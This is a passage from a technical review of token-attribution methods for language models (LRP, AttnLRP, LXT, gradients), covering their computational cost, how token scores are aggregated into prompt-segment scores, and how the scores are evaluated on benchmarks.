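Arras and colleagues timed their own toolbox, LRPx, against the version of LXT available in February 2025, which computed relevance explicitly at each layer. Both computed AttnLRP in single precision on Nvidia V100 and A100 GPUs. Over the first 1,000 sentences of a dataset on subject–verb agreement, LRPx was faster by a median factor of 1.83 to 1.98 on bert-base-uncased and 1.54 to 1.61 on Llama-3.2-1B.

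The explicit version does more computation at almost every step. In LXT's code for a linear layer, the backward pass divides the incoming relevance by the layer's outputs, then multiplies by the weights and by the inputs. The gradient version only multiplies by the weights. The explicit version needs a special function even for the addition that joins a block's output to the residual stream, because each term's share of the relevance depends on its value. An ordinary backward pass copies the gradient to both terms.

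These timings come from very short inputs, which average 11 tokens (maximum 60) in the Llama version of the dataset and 30 in the BERT version. On inputs this short, a GPU may spend much of its time starting operations rather than calculating, which favours the implementation with fewer operations. On a prompt of several thousand tokens, the large matrix multiplications common to both implementations take up more of the time, so the speed-up could well be smaller. Arras and colleagues report no memory figures alongside the timings.

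The comparison also doesn't cover ordinary gradients, because both programs computed AttnLRP. There is no obvious reason for the modified score to be faster than the ordinary score, since it takes the same two passes plus a few small operations. People who use LXT's current gradient version already get the measured gain.

### The larger saving over removing text

The bigger difference in computation is between gradients and leave-one-out. For a prompt of 50 sentences, leave-one-out needs 51 forward passes, one with the full prompt and one without each sentence. Contribution scores for the same prompt need one forward and one backward pass. With frozen weights, a backward pass takes roughly as much calculation as a forward pass, so leave-one-out takes about 25 times as much calculation. This estimate comes from counting passes. The actual difference in time may be smaller, because leave-one-out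 can run several altered prompts at once and doesn't have to store anything for a backward pass.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) measured speed and memory for a related task, scoring a model's internal components instead of its tokens. Its backward method ran faster than activation patching, which replaces a component's values and runs the model again, on four language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Peak memory was about the same for both methods.

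The gradient method can lose its advantage over leave-one-out when someone wants separate scores for many output tokens. The 51 runs of leave-one-out give the change in probability for every token of the answer. The gradient method needs a new backward pass for each target token, so an answer of 100 tokens takes one forward and 100 backward passes, about twice the work of leave-one-out. Summing the logits requires only one backward pass but gives a single list of scores for the whole answer.

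Tan and colleagues had the same problem when they traced relevance between layers, where every internal vector is a separate target. They handled many targets in one backward pass by using the batch dimension, which normally lets a model process several texts at once. They also skipped targets whose relevance was below a fixed threshold. For token scores, one could batch several copies of the same text and select a different output token in each. The copies don't interact, so each gets its own gradients. Batching makes better use of the GPU, but the amount of calculation stays the same and memory use grows with the number of copies.

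### Memory

A backward pass usually needs more memory than a forward pass, because PyTorch has to keep many intermediate results until it has used them. Llama-3.2-1B shows where the memory goes. It has 16 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. For a text of 8,000 tokens in bfloat16, which takes two bytes per number, the sizes are:

| Stored numbers | Per layer | Whole model |
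|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, if written out in full | 4.1 GB | 66 GB |
| Residual stream | 0.03 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Logits at every position | – | 2.1 GB |

The model's own weights take a little over 2 GB. The attention weights grow with the square of the text's length, and they alone would exceed the memory of either GPU that Arras and colleagues used (32 GB and 40 GB).

Attention kernels such as FlashAttention solve this part of the problem by processing the attention matrix in small blocks, without ever writing the whole matrix to the GPU's main memory. In *FlashAttention* (2022), the timings for standard PyTorch attention stop at 4,096 tokens, while those for FlashAttention continue to 65,536. But the kernel still calculates every entry, so the arithmetic grows with the square of the length, as *LazyFlash* (2026) points out. In one set of the 2022 timings, going from 4,096 to 8,192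 tokens multiplied the time by 3.9.

*LazyFlash* speeds up the backward pass through attention by up to 5.7 times by skipping blocks that contribute little to the gradient. It chooses which blocks to keep partly at random and rescales those so that the gradient estimate is correct on average. This suits training, where the errors can average out over many steps. Attribution usually relies on a single backward pass, so the random errors would remain in the scores.

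Gradient checkpointing reduces the remaining memory. The software keeps only some of the intermediate results, such as the residual stream at the start of each layer, and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or roughly 50% more calculation. If the attention weights in the table were written out in full, the software would hold them for only one layer at a time, which would take 4.1 GB instead of 66 GB. In Hugging Face, checkpointing works only in training mode, which normally turns on dropout, the random zeroing of activations. LXT's patch sets the dropout rate to zero, so the model's output stays the same.

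*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the page that accompanies the LXT software package, lists $O(1)$ computation and $O(\sqrt{N})$ memory for a model of $N$ layers. The $O(1)$ figure makes sense only as a count of passes, because each pass goes through every layer and takes longer in a deeper model. The $O(\sqrt{N})$ figure is consistent with checkpointing that saves the residual stream once every $\sqrt{N}$ layers.

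The script computes logits at all 8,000 positions, but the target uses only the logits at positions that predict the answer. Applying the final matrix only at those positions saves most of the 2.1 GB.

Storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts their size to about a quarter. LXT supports such quantised models, but its documentation recommends accumulating the relevance in bfloat16 to avoid numerical errors. For Mixtral 8x7B, a much larger model, LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* estimates about 30 GB of GPU memory with 4-bit weights. The scores then explain the quantised model, so if the answer came from the original model, it is worth checking that the quantised one still gives it a high probability.

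Lower precision in the calculation itself seems to matter less. Arras and colleagues used double precision for most of their models and bfloat16 for Llama-3.2-3B, and report that precision had almost no effect on their accuracy measures. Those measures are averages over thousands of sentences, so the scores for a single sentence may have changed more.

### LXT and its alternatives in 2026

LXT, now at version 2.1, supports Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Qwen 3 also works, but its scores are skewed toward the first token, according to a warning on the package page that is missing from the list of models in LXT's documentation. The skew matters particularly for heatmaps, because the tutorial divides all scores by the largest one before drawing them, so a huge score on the first token would make the rest of the prompt look irrelevant.

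For GPT-2, the tutorial offers LRP with constant attention weights, which it calls CP-LRP, as an alternative to the contrastive target. LXT recommends CP-LRP based on results from Arras and colleagues, and users select it by passing `cp_LRP` to the patch.

LXT's developers no longer maintain the explicit version, and they warn that Hugging Face's regular updates will break dependencies. They tested version 2.1 with Transformers 4.52.4 and PyTorch 2.6.0, but Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documents Transformers 5.12, so installing the tested versions is safer. That page also describes how to switch attention kernels while a program is running. LXT applies some of its changes to the attention functions, so a kernel added after patching might bypass them. The model would still produce the right text, with no sign that the scores were wrong.

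According to LXT's licence note, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. The note presents this limit as a consequence of the BSD 3-clause licence, but the standard text of that licence contains no such limit, so it would have to come from the patent. Writing a new implementation might therefore not avoid the restriction, and a company should get legal advice before building a product on LRP.

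Captum, the general attribution library for PyTorch, offers ordinary gradient methods and methods that remove or replace text, so it is useful for comparisons with LXT as long as both use the same target. Captum explains the log-probability of a given output by default, according to Miglani and colleagues, while LXT's tutorial explains a logit. Some of Captum's gradient methods also need more computation. For example, Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a reference and noisy copies of the input, according to Captum's *attribution algorithms*. Inseq and Ecco are libraries for text models that build on Captum and focus on gradient scores for single tokens.

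A newer program, DynamicLRP, is meant to work with any architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) defines LRP rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. The program goes backward through PyTorch's record of the forward run and applies the matching rule at each step. But PyTorch discards some of the numbers these rules need. For instance, it doesn't keep the two terms of an addition, because the gradient doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP postpones such a step, continues backward until it reaches a result PyTorch stored, and recomputes the missing numbers from there.

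Across 15 models, including speech models and a state space model, the rules covered 31,464 of 31,465 operations. Lee and colleagues prove that the running time grows at the same rate as a standard backward pass's, although this doesn't determine how many seconds a given model takes.

DynamicLRP gives different scores from AttnLRP. If a sum of 5 and −4 has a relevance of 1, the usual LRP rule assigns 5 and −4 to the two terms, while DynamicLRP divides the relevance by absolute size and assigns 0.56 and 0.44. In Lee and colleagues' own tests on Llama-3.2-1B, which removed tokens in order of their scores, AttnLRP scored 3.73 against DynamicLRP's 3.18 on film reviews and 3.16 against 2.59 on Wikipedia text (higher is better). They put this down to DynamicLRP spreading relevance over more tokens, which lowers its score on rank-based measures. LXT therefore looks like the better choice for Llama,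 and DynamicLRP is mainly of interest for models that LXT doesn't support.

### Checking an implementation

Most mistakes in this method produce plausible scores and no error message, so it helps to test the code on a short text first. Single or double precision is best for this test, because rounding in bfloat16 can hide small errors.

A first check on the script is that the last answer token's score must be exactly zero, since nothing in the target comes after it. A different value usually means that the code reads the logits one position too late. If the software generated the answer by always picking the most probable token, the largest logit in each row should also belong to the recorded token.

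The logits with and without the patch must also match, apart from rounding. It is safest to compute the two sets in separate programs. This comparison tests only the forward pass.

The backward pass can be tested on a toy model with no biases and no softmax. All the remaining AttnLRP rules conserve relevance, so the scores must add up to the target. Take a single head with a query of 2, a key of 3 and a value of 4, and let the output be their product, 24. The correct scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the code doesn't halve the gradient of the query–key product, all three scores are 12 and the total is 36. If it halves neither product, the total is 72. A full block with RMSNorm and a gated MLP should pass the same test, and failing to detach the divisor in RMSNorm will also change the total. The softmax needs a separate comparison with its rule.

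The last check is to compare the scores with those from LXT's explicit version, which LXT still recommends for debugging. TinyLlama is small enough for this. The two versions need different code at the end:

| | Gradient version | Explicit version |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass starts with | 1 | the logit's value |
| Result stored at the embedding | modified gradient | relevance |
| Final step | multiply by the embedding, then sum | sum |

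Multiplying the explicit result by the embedding would count the embedding twice. For an output span, the explicit version has to start each logit with its own value, for example with `chosen.backward(chosen)`. If the code instead adds up the logits and starts from the total, PyTorch's ordinary rule for sums passes the whole total to every logit. With the correct starting values, the two sets of scores should match, apart from rounding and the explicit version's stabiliser.

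## From token scores to statements about parts of the prompt

The script returns one signed number per token, but people usually want to know about larger parts of a prompt, such as whether the instructions mattered more than the examples. Combining token scores into scores for these parts takes several steps of arithmetic. Each step discards some information, and different choices can change which part ranks first.

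### Signs and absolute values

A token's score is positive if it raised the target and negative if it lowered it. In an example from LXT's tutorial, a BERT model that judges whether sentences are grammatical wrongly accepts one containing "they has lots of parameters". The word "has" gets a negative score for "acceptable", so it counted against the model's answer. Taking absolute values would make "has" look like a reason for accepting the sentence.

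However, the sign of a score is a poor way to pick out the evidence for an output. Arras and colleagues tested this on sentences where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, using the difference between the two logits as the target. They counted a token as correctly classified if it belonged to the verb's subject and had a positive score, or if it lay outside the subject and had a score of zero or below. Random scores classified 50% of the tokens correctly, while AttnLRP scores classified 33% to 41% correctly, depending on the model. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the test's assumption about signs, which seems fair because other words can also support the right verb. For example, "these" in "these keys" already indicates a plural.

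Absolute values are useful because they don't change if all the signs flip, as can happen with GPT-2's negative logits. But the result depends on whether one takes them before or after adding the contributions to different output words. Savoldi and colleagues add first, so contributions of 2 and −2 to two words cancel. Taking absolute values first would give 4, but requires a separate backward pass for each output token.

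The same choice arises when adding up the scores of the tokens in a segment. Scores of +3 and −2 add up to 1 if the signs are kept and 5 if absolute values are used. For ordinary scores, the signed sum estimates how far the target would fall if all the embeddings in the segment became zero at once, because the first-order approximation adds the separate effects. For LRP scores, the signed sum is the exact drop in the frozen model. The sum of absolute values is only an upper limit on the estimated effect of zeroing any selection of those tokens.

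Summing absolute values also makes noise look like influence. Suppose the scores of irrelevant tokens are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The signed sum of 60 such tokens typically lies within about 8 of zero, but their absolute values add up to about 48. A short segment with a single decisive token scoring 10 would rank below those 60 irrelevant tokens.

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) drops the signs even earlier. It uses attribution scores to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. Its version of Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient and the embedding coordinate by coordinate, then takes the length of the resulting vector instead of adding up its entries. For the token with the embedding $(1, 2)$ and the gradient $(0.5, -0.25)$, the products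 are 0.5 and −0.5, so the dot product is 0 but the length is 0.71. The other token from that example has a dot product of 0.2 and a length of 0.72, so the two tokens look almost equally important when scored by length.

Rahimi and colleagues chose the length because earlier work had found it easier to interpret. They then added up the lengths of the token vectors in each word, which makes the result depend on the tokenizer. If a word consists of two tokens whose vectors have lengths 3 and 4, the sum is 7, but the length of the two vectors joined is 5. To measure the size of gradients, Arras and colleagues used sums of absolute values or squared lengths, which avoid this problem because both add up consistently.

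### Normalisation and special tokens

LXT's tutorial and Savoldi and colleagues both divide all scores by the largest absolute score. This preserves the ranking within one output but makes it impossible to compare the sizes of scores between outputs. For example, scores of 10, 5 and 1 produce the same heatmap as scores of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, because both sets become 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

Averages over many outputs then depend heavily on the token with the largest score in each output. If that score rises from 10 to 100, the other tokens' normalised scores fall to a tenth of their previous values, even though their raw scores haven't changed.

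Normalising scores separately for each part of a prompt and then ranking them together causes a worse problem. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) shortens prompts by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens. It runs each sentence through a small encoder model on its own, rescales the scores by that sentence's minimum and maximum, and then ranks the tokens of the whole prompt together. Every sentence then has a token with the highest possible score, so the top token of an irrelevant sentence ties with the top token of the most important one.

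Another option is to divide each score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1. Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025) did this in *What Triggers my Model?*, which examines how words in English sentences that leave a person's gender open led OPUS-MT, a translation model, to choose a masculine or feminine form in German. After normalising, they removed the word for the person, punctuation, articles and the end-of-sentence token, which had been among the highest-scoring tokens. The remaining scores add up to less than 1, by an amount that varies from sentence to sentence, so a fixed cut-off is stricter in some sentences than in others.

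They compared four rules for deciding which words count as influential, and checked how many of the selected words human annotators had also marked as affecting their impression of the person's gender:

| Rule | Best setting | Also marked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Top share of the words | 5% | 81.67% |
| Top word only | – | 81.67% |
| Every word above a fixed score | 0.06 | 78.72% |
| Fewest words that make up a given share of the remaining total | 20% | 83.33% |

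The fixed cut-off did worst, as one would expect. But the differences are small for a set of 60 sentences, and Hackenbuchner and colleagues picked the best setting for each rule on those same sentences, so the result doesn't show that the last rule would do best on other sentences.

Special tokens, such as the markers that open a text or a speaker's turn, often receive large scores. Arras and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit, another attribution method, gave high importance to Llama's start-of-text marker. LXT's scores for Qwen 3 are similarly skewed toward the first token.

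Leaving a special token out of the list doesn't affect the raw scores of the other tokens, but it does change the maximum and the total. Suppose a marker scores 10 and two words score 2 and 1. Divided by the maximum, the words' scores are 0.2 and 0.1 with the marker included, and 1 and 0.5 without it. A heatmap that leaves out the marker is easier to read, but it hides that 77% of the total went to a token with no content of its own, so it is useful to report the excluded share next to the heatmap.

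### From tokens to segments

There are four common ways to score a whole segment: the sum of its token scores, their mean, their maximum, and the number or share of the top-ranked tokens that it contains. These methods can rank segments completely differently. Suppose a prompt has guidelines of 60 tokens that score 0.5 each, a question of 20 tokens with one score of 12 and the rest at 0.1, and a label of 5 tokens that score 1 each. The guidelines have the highest sum (30), the label has the highest mean (1), and the question has the highest maximum (12).

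| Segment | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Places in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Question | 13.9 | 0.7 | 12 | 1 |
| Label | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The sum is the only one of the first three measures that doesn't depend on where we draw the boundaries. If we split the guidelines in two, the two sums still add up to 30. But longer segments tend to have larger sums, especially if we sum absolute values.

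The mean removes this advantage but penalises filler. Adding 20 tokens with a score of zero to the question would halve its mean without changing what it contributed. Walker and Ewetz use the mean to turn token scores into sentence scores, averaging over all pairs of tokens with one from each sentence.

Scoring a segment by its highest token score leaves out all its other tokens and favours long segments. If the scores were random, the highest score across a 60-token segment and a 20-token segment would fall in the longer one 75% of the time.

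Counting places in the top 10 treats the score of 12 the same as a score of 0.5, and ignores every token below tenth place. The count also depends on segment length. With random scores in a 400-token prompt, a 60-token segment would hold 1.5 of the top 10 places on average, and a 20-token segment 0.5. Counting how often a segment appears in the top 10 at all has the same problem, since the longer segment would appear for 81% of outputs and the shorter one for 40%.

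One correction is to divide a segment's share of the top places by its share of the tokens. In a 400-token prompt, a 60-token segment with three of the top ten places has 30% of the places and 15% of the tokens, which is twice what chance would give. Like the mean, this correction penalises segments that contain filler. Comparing the same segment across different targets is safer because its length stays the same.

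The effect of length is easy to see in Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins's *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024). They prompted Llama 2 and several Tower models (versions of Llama 2 adapted for translation) with five example translations followed by a sentence to translate. The models translated between English and German and between English and Russian, in both directions. The attribution method, ALTI, tracks how much each token's vector mixes into the others from layer to layer. They summed the token contributions in each part of the prompt, then averaged these sums over the output tokens.

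Earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In the models not trained on parallel texts (the same text in two languages), the first of the five examples scored highest in over 95% of cases. Length is unlikely to explain this, because Zaranis and colleagues had shuffled the examples. The original sentence in each example also contributed more than its translation. This held in both translation directions, so one language having more tokens can't be the only reason.

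When Zaranis and colleagues put a task description at the start of the prompt, it scored far below the examples. They concluded that position alone doesn't determine how much a part contributes. This third finding is less secure because the description was a single line asking for a translation from one language to the other, and summing token scores puts such a short segment at a disadvantage. Comparing scores per token would be a better test.

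### A worked case: gender-neutral translation

Savoldi and colleagues had tested five open models on gender-neutral translation into four languages. For the context analysis they chose the best one, Qwen 2.5 72B, and divided its context into these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| System prompt | One sentence describing the model as a translator specialised in gender-neutral language |
| Preamble | The task and its two rules: write "gendered" and use gendered language if the English states a gender, otherwise write "neutral" and use neutral language |
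| Guidelines | Advice for the target language, such as using collective nouns and avoiding masculine forms for people in general |
| Four examples | Two gendered, then two neutral, each with an English sentence, a label and a translation |
| Source | The English sentence to translate |
| Label | The model's own "gendered" or "neutral", which it writes before the translation |

To explain the label, they used about 4,000 outputs with a correct label, balanced across the four languages and between sentences that state a gender and sentences that leave it open. To explain the translation, they used only sentences that leave the gender open, where a neutral translation is the right answer. Language experts checked Qwen's translations by hand and kept only those that were entirely gendered or entirely neutral, which left 400 to 600 per language pair.

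Savoldi and colleagues left out the chat markers throughout. For the translation, they also left out the source sentence, because its tokens always scored highest and made the other parts hard to compare. They measured how often tokens from each part appeared in the top 10 and averaged the results over the four languages.

For the label, the preamble ranked first by a wide margin. The gendered examples ranked higher when the source sentence specified a gender, and the neutral examples ranked higher when it didn't. The source sentence contributed little. It contributed slightly more when it specified a gender, and words such as "he", "she" and "her" were then often among the top tokens.

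For the translation, the top contributions were spread more widely, mainly across the guidelines, the preamble and the translations in the neutral examples. The model's own label, which was always "neutral" in these cases, contributed about as much when the translation was gendered as when it was neutral.

### How well the scores support these findings

The preamble leads the system prompt partly because it is longer. In the version of the prompt printed in the paper, the preamble has about 55 words and the system prompt has 10, so if scores were random, the preamble would have more than five times as many top-ranked tokens. Length is less likely to explain its lead over the four examples, which contain full sentences from the European Parliament in two languages. An appendix also gives the average contribution of each part, which is less sensitive to length.

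The preamble's high ranking may also come from the choice of target. The preamble's rules contain the words "gendered" and "neutral" and tell the model to write one of them, which probably raises the logits of both labels. If the target is just one label's logit, that increase counts as a contribution even if it doesn't affect which label the model chooses. The software also forced every output into a fixed format, so the model didn't need the preamble to produce a label. The difference between the two labels' logits would be a better target.

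Savoldi and colleagues argue that the preamble explains why the models are so good at choosing the label, since it was present in every version of the prompt. Their experiments can't test this claim, because they removed the guidelines and the system prompt, separately and together, but never the preamble. Averaged over the languages, neutral translation was most accurate with both parts and least accurate with neither, while accuracy on the label changed little. This agrees with the scores, which rank the guidelines among the main contributors to the translation but not to the label. However, these results are averages over many sentences. Savoldi and colleagues didn't test whether removing the highest-scoring tokens from a particular prompt changes its output.

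The study's claim that Qwen does not use the source sentence to predict the label "neutral" is too strong. Within a language pair, only the source sentence changes, while the instructions and examples stay the same. The software always picked the most probable token, so the source sentence must determine whether Qwen writes "neutral" or "gendered". Savoldi and colleagues suggest that the model checks for words such as "he" or "she" and defaults to "neutral" when it finds none. If so, the model is using the source sentence, but its prediction depends on the absence of a word, and contribution scores can only be assigned to words that are present.

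The finding about the model's own label has a similar weakness. Suppose the label "neutral" has a score of +3 for a neutral translation and −3 for a gendered one, because it made the neutral wording more likely and the gendered wording less likely. Both scores have an absolute value of 3, so the label appears to make no difference when the signs are dropped. Signed scores could distinguish this case from one where the label has no effect. There is some separate evidence that the label has limited control over the translation, since the five models often produced a gendered translation after writing "neutral", although Qwen was more consistent than most in German and Spanish.

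The role of the neutral examples in the translation is also uncertain. They always came third and fourth, closer to the output than the gendered ones, and the translation analysis covered only sentences that call for neutral wording. The study therefore can't separate the effect of an example's neutrality from the effect of its position. This is less of a concern for the label, because the gendered and neutral examples changed rank from sentence to sentence while their positions stayed the same.

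Leaving out the source sentence also limits the conclusions about the translation. The top 10 contains the ten highest scores among the instructions, examples and label, so it doesn't show how these compare with the source sentence's scores. In one of Zaranis and colleagues' cases, the model copied the translation from the first example. The source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as that example, a warning sign that an analysis without the source sentence would miss.

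Scoring whole translations may dilute the effects of gender, so Savoldi and colleagues plan to use the dataset's paired gendered and neutral translations to focus on the words that mark gender. Hackenbuchner, who worked on both studies, and her colleagues used a similar approach with OPUS-MT. They rewrote the model's German translation by hand in the other gender and computed scores for the choice between the two versions at the first token where they differ, such as "der" and "die".

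This should work less well for neutral wording, which often changes the structure of a sentence. In one German pair from Savoldi and colleagues' dataset, "Die Rentner" (the pensioners) becomes "Die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement). The versions first differ at the noun, where the choice about gender is made. In the Spanish pair for the same sentence, "Los pensionistas están" (the pensioners are) becomes "Hay pensionistas que están" (there are pensioners who are). These versions first differ at "Los" and "Hay", so the scores would mix the choice of gender with the choice of how to begin the sentence.

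## Testing the scores against known evidence and against removing text

The scores in the translation study may well identify the right parts of the prompt, but we can't confirm this from the scores alone. One check is to use sentences where grammar determines which word the output should depend on, and see whether that word scores high. Another is to remove the high-scoring text and measure how much the output changes.

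### Sentences where grammar gives the answer

The agreement benchmark of Arras and colleagues consists of sentences like one beginning "The keys to the old cabinet". The next verb should be "are" because "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. If a model assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", it has probably relied on "keys", so a good method should give that word a high score.

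Arras and colleagues started from 29,985 Wikipedia sentences that other researchers had collected for testing grammar. Each sentence has one to four nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. A parser identified the subject. They dropped sentences where the parser found no suitable subject or where a verb form took more than one token. This left 28,602 sentences for GPT-2, 28,629 for Llama 3 and 28,472 for BERT. GPT-2 and Llama 3 receive only the text before the verb, while BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked. The subject is a single token in 85% to 97% of the sentences, depending on the tokenizer.

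The target is the logit of the preferred verb form minus the logit of the other form. Arras and colleagues scored only the sentences where the model preferred the correct form, which made up 92% to 97% of the total.

Suppose the six tokens of "The keys to the old cabinet" get scores of 0.1, 0.9, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2. In the pointing game, a sentence is a success if either of its two highest-scoring tokens belongs to the subject. This sentence succeeds because "keys" ranks second, behind "cabinet". The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the subject's highest-scoring token, here 1/2. Relevance mass is the subject's share of all positive scores, here 0.9 out of 2.6, or about 0.35. The benchmark averages each measure over all sentences.

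The pointing game gave these results:

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT2-small | bert-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.365 | 0.262 | 0.292 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.283 | 0.592 | 0.775 |
| LRP | 0.690 | 0.738 | 0.688 |
| AttnLRP | 0.884 | 0.705 | 0.775 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.690 | 0.867 | – |
| Random scores | 0.241 | 0.277 | 0.080 |

On GPT2-small, the ordinary score did no better than random scores. On Llama it did somewhat better, and on BERT it was well above chance but far behind AttnLRP. Random scores did worst on BERT because its inputs are longer.

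On BERT and GPT-2, the size of the gradient worked much better than the ordinary score, which multiplies the same gradient by the embedding. So multiplying the true gradient by the embedding can make the score worse. This fits the earlier finding that normalisation cancels much of the response that the dot product measures.

The other measures lead to similar conclusions. On Llama-3.2-1B, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.814 for AttnLRP, 0.407 for the ordinary score and 0.326 for random scores. The relevance mass was 0.387, 0.183 and 0.127 respectively, so even AttnLRP gives more than half of its positive relevance to words other than the subject.

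The best method depends on the model family. ALTI-Logit, which holds the attention weights constant and doesn't trace relevance back through the MLP blocks, did best on GPT-2. AttnLRP did best on Llama and tied for first with the size of the gradient on BERT. Results were similar for the larger model in each family, with AttnLRP scoring 0.885 on Llama-3.2-3B and ALTI-Logit scoring the same on GPT2-XL. Arras and colleagues write that they can't yet explain the differences. GPT-2's biases and position vectors, which absorb relevance that never reaches the token scores, don't seem to be a sufficient explanation, because BERT has both and AttnLRP still beats LRP there.

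### What the benchmark takes for granted

The test assumes that the model uses the subject to choose the verb, which is likely because the other nouns point to the wrong verb form and the models nearly always choose the right one. But a method that correctly reported the model's use of another clue, such as "these" before "keys", would score lower.

A rule that always picked the first noun would probably score high without using the model, because the subject comes before the misleading nouns. This matters less for the methods in the table, which compute their scores from the model and have no list of nouns to choose from.

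Mistakes in the expected answers can affect scores more than the choice of method does. According to Arras and colleagues, an earlier benchmark of this kind marked the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT2-small was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones, compared with 0.71 for LRP on the corrected labels. The new benchmark's labels also contain some parser mistakes, but these should affect all methods about equally.

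The short inputs are a more serious limit for anyone who wants to explain a long prompt. One word stands out easily among about ten tokens, but in a prompt of several thousand, many small errors can add up, and the evidence may be spread over several sentences.

### Removing tokens in order of their scores

Removal tests need only a ranking of the tokens by score, not a known answer. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat and colleagues reported low faithfulness for the ordinary score and said their method outperformed existing ones by a large margin. The models they tested included Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5.

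*Layer-wise Target Propagation* provides more recent figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper tests its own method, LTP, against others by replacing the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measuring the probability of the correct next token. A good ranking makes this probability fall quickly. It then does the opposite and zeros everything except the highest-ranked tokens, where a good ranking keeps the probability high. The overall result is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first:

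| Ranking | Factual sentences | Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient without the embedding | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary score | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The ordinary score was barely better than random on the factual sentences and film reviews, even though the test should suit it. The test sets embeddings to zero, and the score estimates the effect of that change. Either the gradient changes too much as an embedding is reduced to zero, or the effect of zeroing several tokens together isn't the sum of their separate effects.

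On SQuAD the ordinary score was informative, but average attention weights did much better, despite the reasons to distrust them. SQuAD answers usually appear word for word in the passage, so a model can attend to the answer and copy it. Compared with LTP, attention weights did less well on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

LTP also provides indirect evidence about the modified score, because its default rules are almost the same as AttnLRP's. It holds the divisor in the normalisation layers constant and uses the ordinary gradient at the softmax. It gives half the weight to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, the same split that results from halving both products in an attention head. In the paper's tests of different weights on the factual sentences, token rankings were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the paths that carry content, such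 as the values. Putting all the weight on those paths roughly corresponds to LRP with constant attention weights, so this result is consistent with AttnLRP's lead over LRP on Llama in the agreement benchmark.

The paper acknowledges that zeroed embeddings are unnatural inputs. As a check, it compared LTP's scores for 1,024 attention heads with the effects of activation patching on 200 sentences. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. But the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. The order of low-scoring tokens in a long prompt may well be mostly noise too.

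### Explaining mistakes on real benchmarks

Tan and colleagues also ran a removal test on 60 benchmark mistakes, drawn at random from those they had explained by comparing the wrong token's logit with a better token's. They masked the highest-ranked tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens for AttnLRP, 2.0 for LRP with constant attention weights, and 3.7 for the plain gradient. The first two methods succeeded in all 60 cases, while the plain gradient failed in two.

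The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. If the baseline is the size of the gradient, it has no sign, so its ranking mixes words that supported the wrong token with words that opposed it. Masking an opposing word makes the mistake more likely. The ordinary score has a sign and might have done better, but Tan and colleagues didn't include it. They also didn't include a random ranking, so it is unclear how many tokens one would have to mask if they were chosen at random. When the wrong token is no longer the model's top prediction, the new top prediction may also be wrong.

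The 60 cases came from all four benchmarks. Inputs average 12,374 tokens in the agent benchmark, GAIA2, and between 54 and 169 tokens in the others. The published figures are averages over all cases, so they don't show whether the advantage holds for long prompts.

Tan and colleagues also measured how concentrated the scores are. The ten highest-ranked content tokens held 52% of the total for AttnLRP, 51% for LRP with constant attention weights and 44% for the gradient. A concentrated heatmap is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, since a method that put its entire score on one randomly chosen token would be the most concentrated.

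Tan and colleagues used the heatmaps to examine a case in which Qwen3-0.6B was asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas, but soon used a comma. The gradient gave high scores to "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". In the larger Qwen3-4B, "commas" had a clearly negative score, meaning that it counted against writing a comma, but in the smaller model it did not. Tan and colleagues conclude that the smaller model gave the instruction too little weight, which they found to be the most common pattern across their cases. This explanation is plausible, and one could test it by deleting the instruction from the larger model's prompt to see whether it then uses commas.

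Interpreting heatmaps is less objective than computing them. Two annotators independently judged whether each mistake was explained by the token scores, by a more detailed graph of the model's layers, or by neither. They initially agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the programming cases. After they discussed their criteria, agreement on the programming cases rose to 88%. Many mathematics mistakes remained unexplained. For example, Qwen3-0.6B continued "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" with a 0 instead of a 1, and the scores of the input tokens do little to explain how a model calculates a power.

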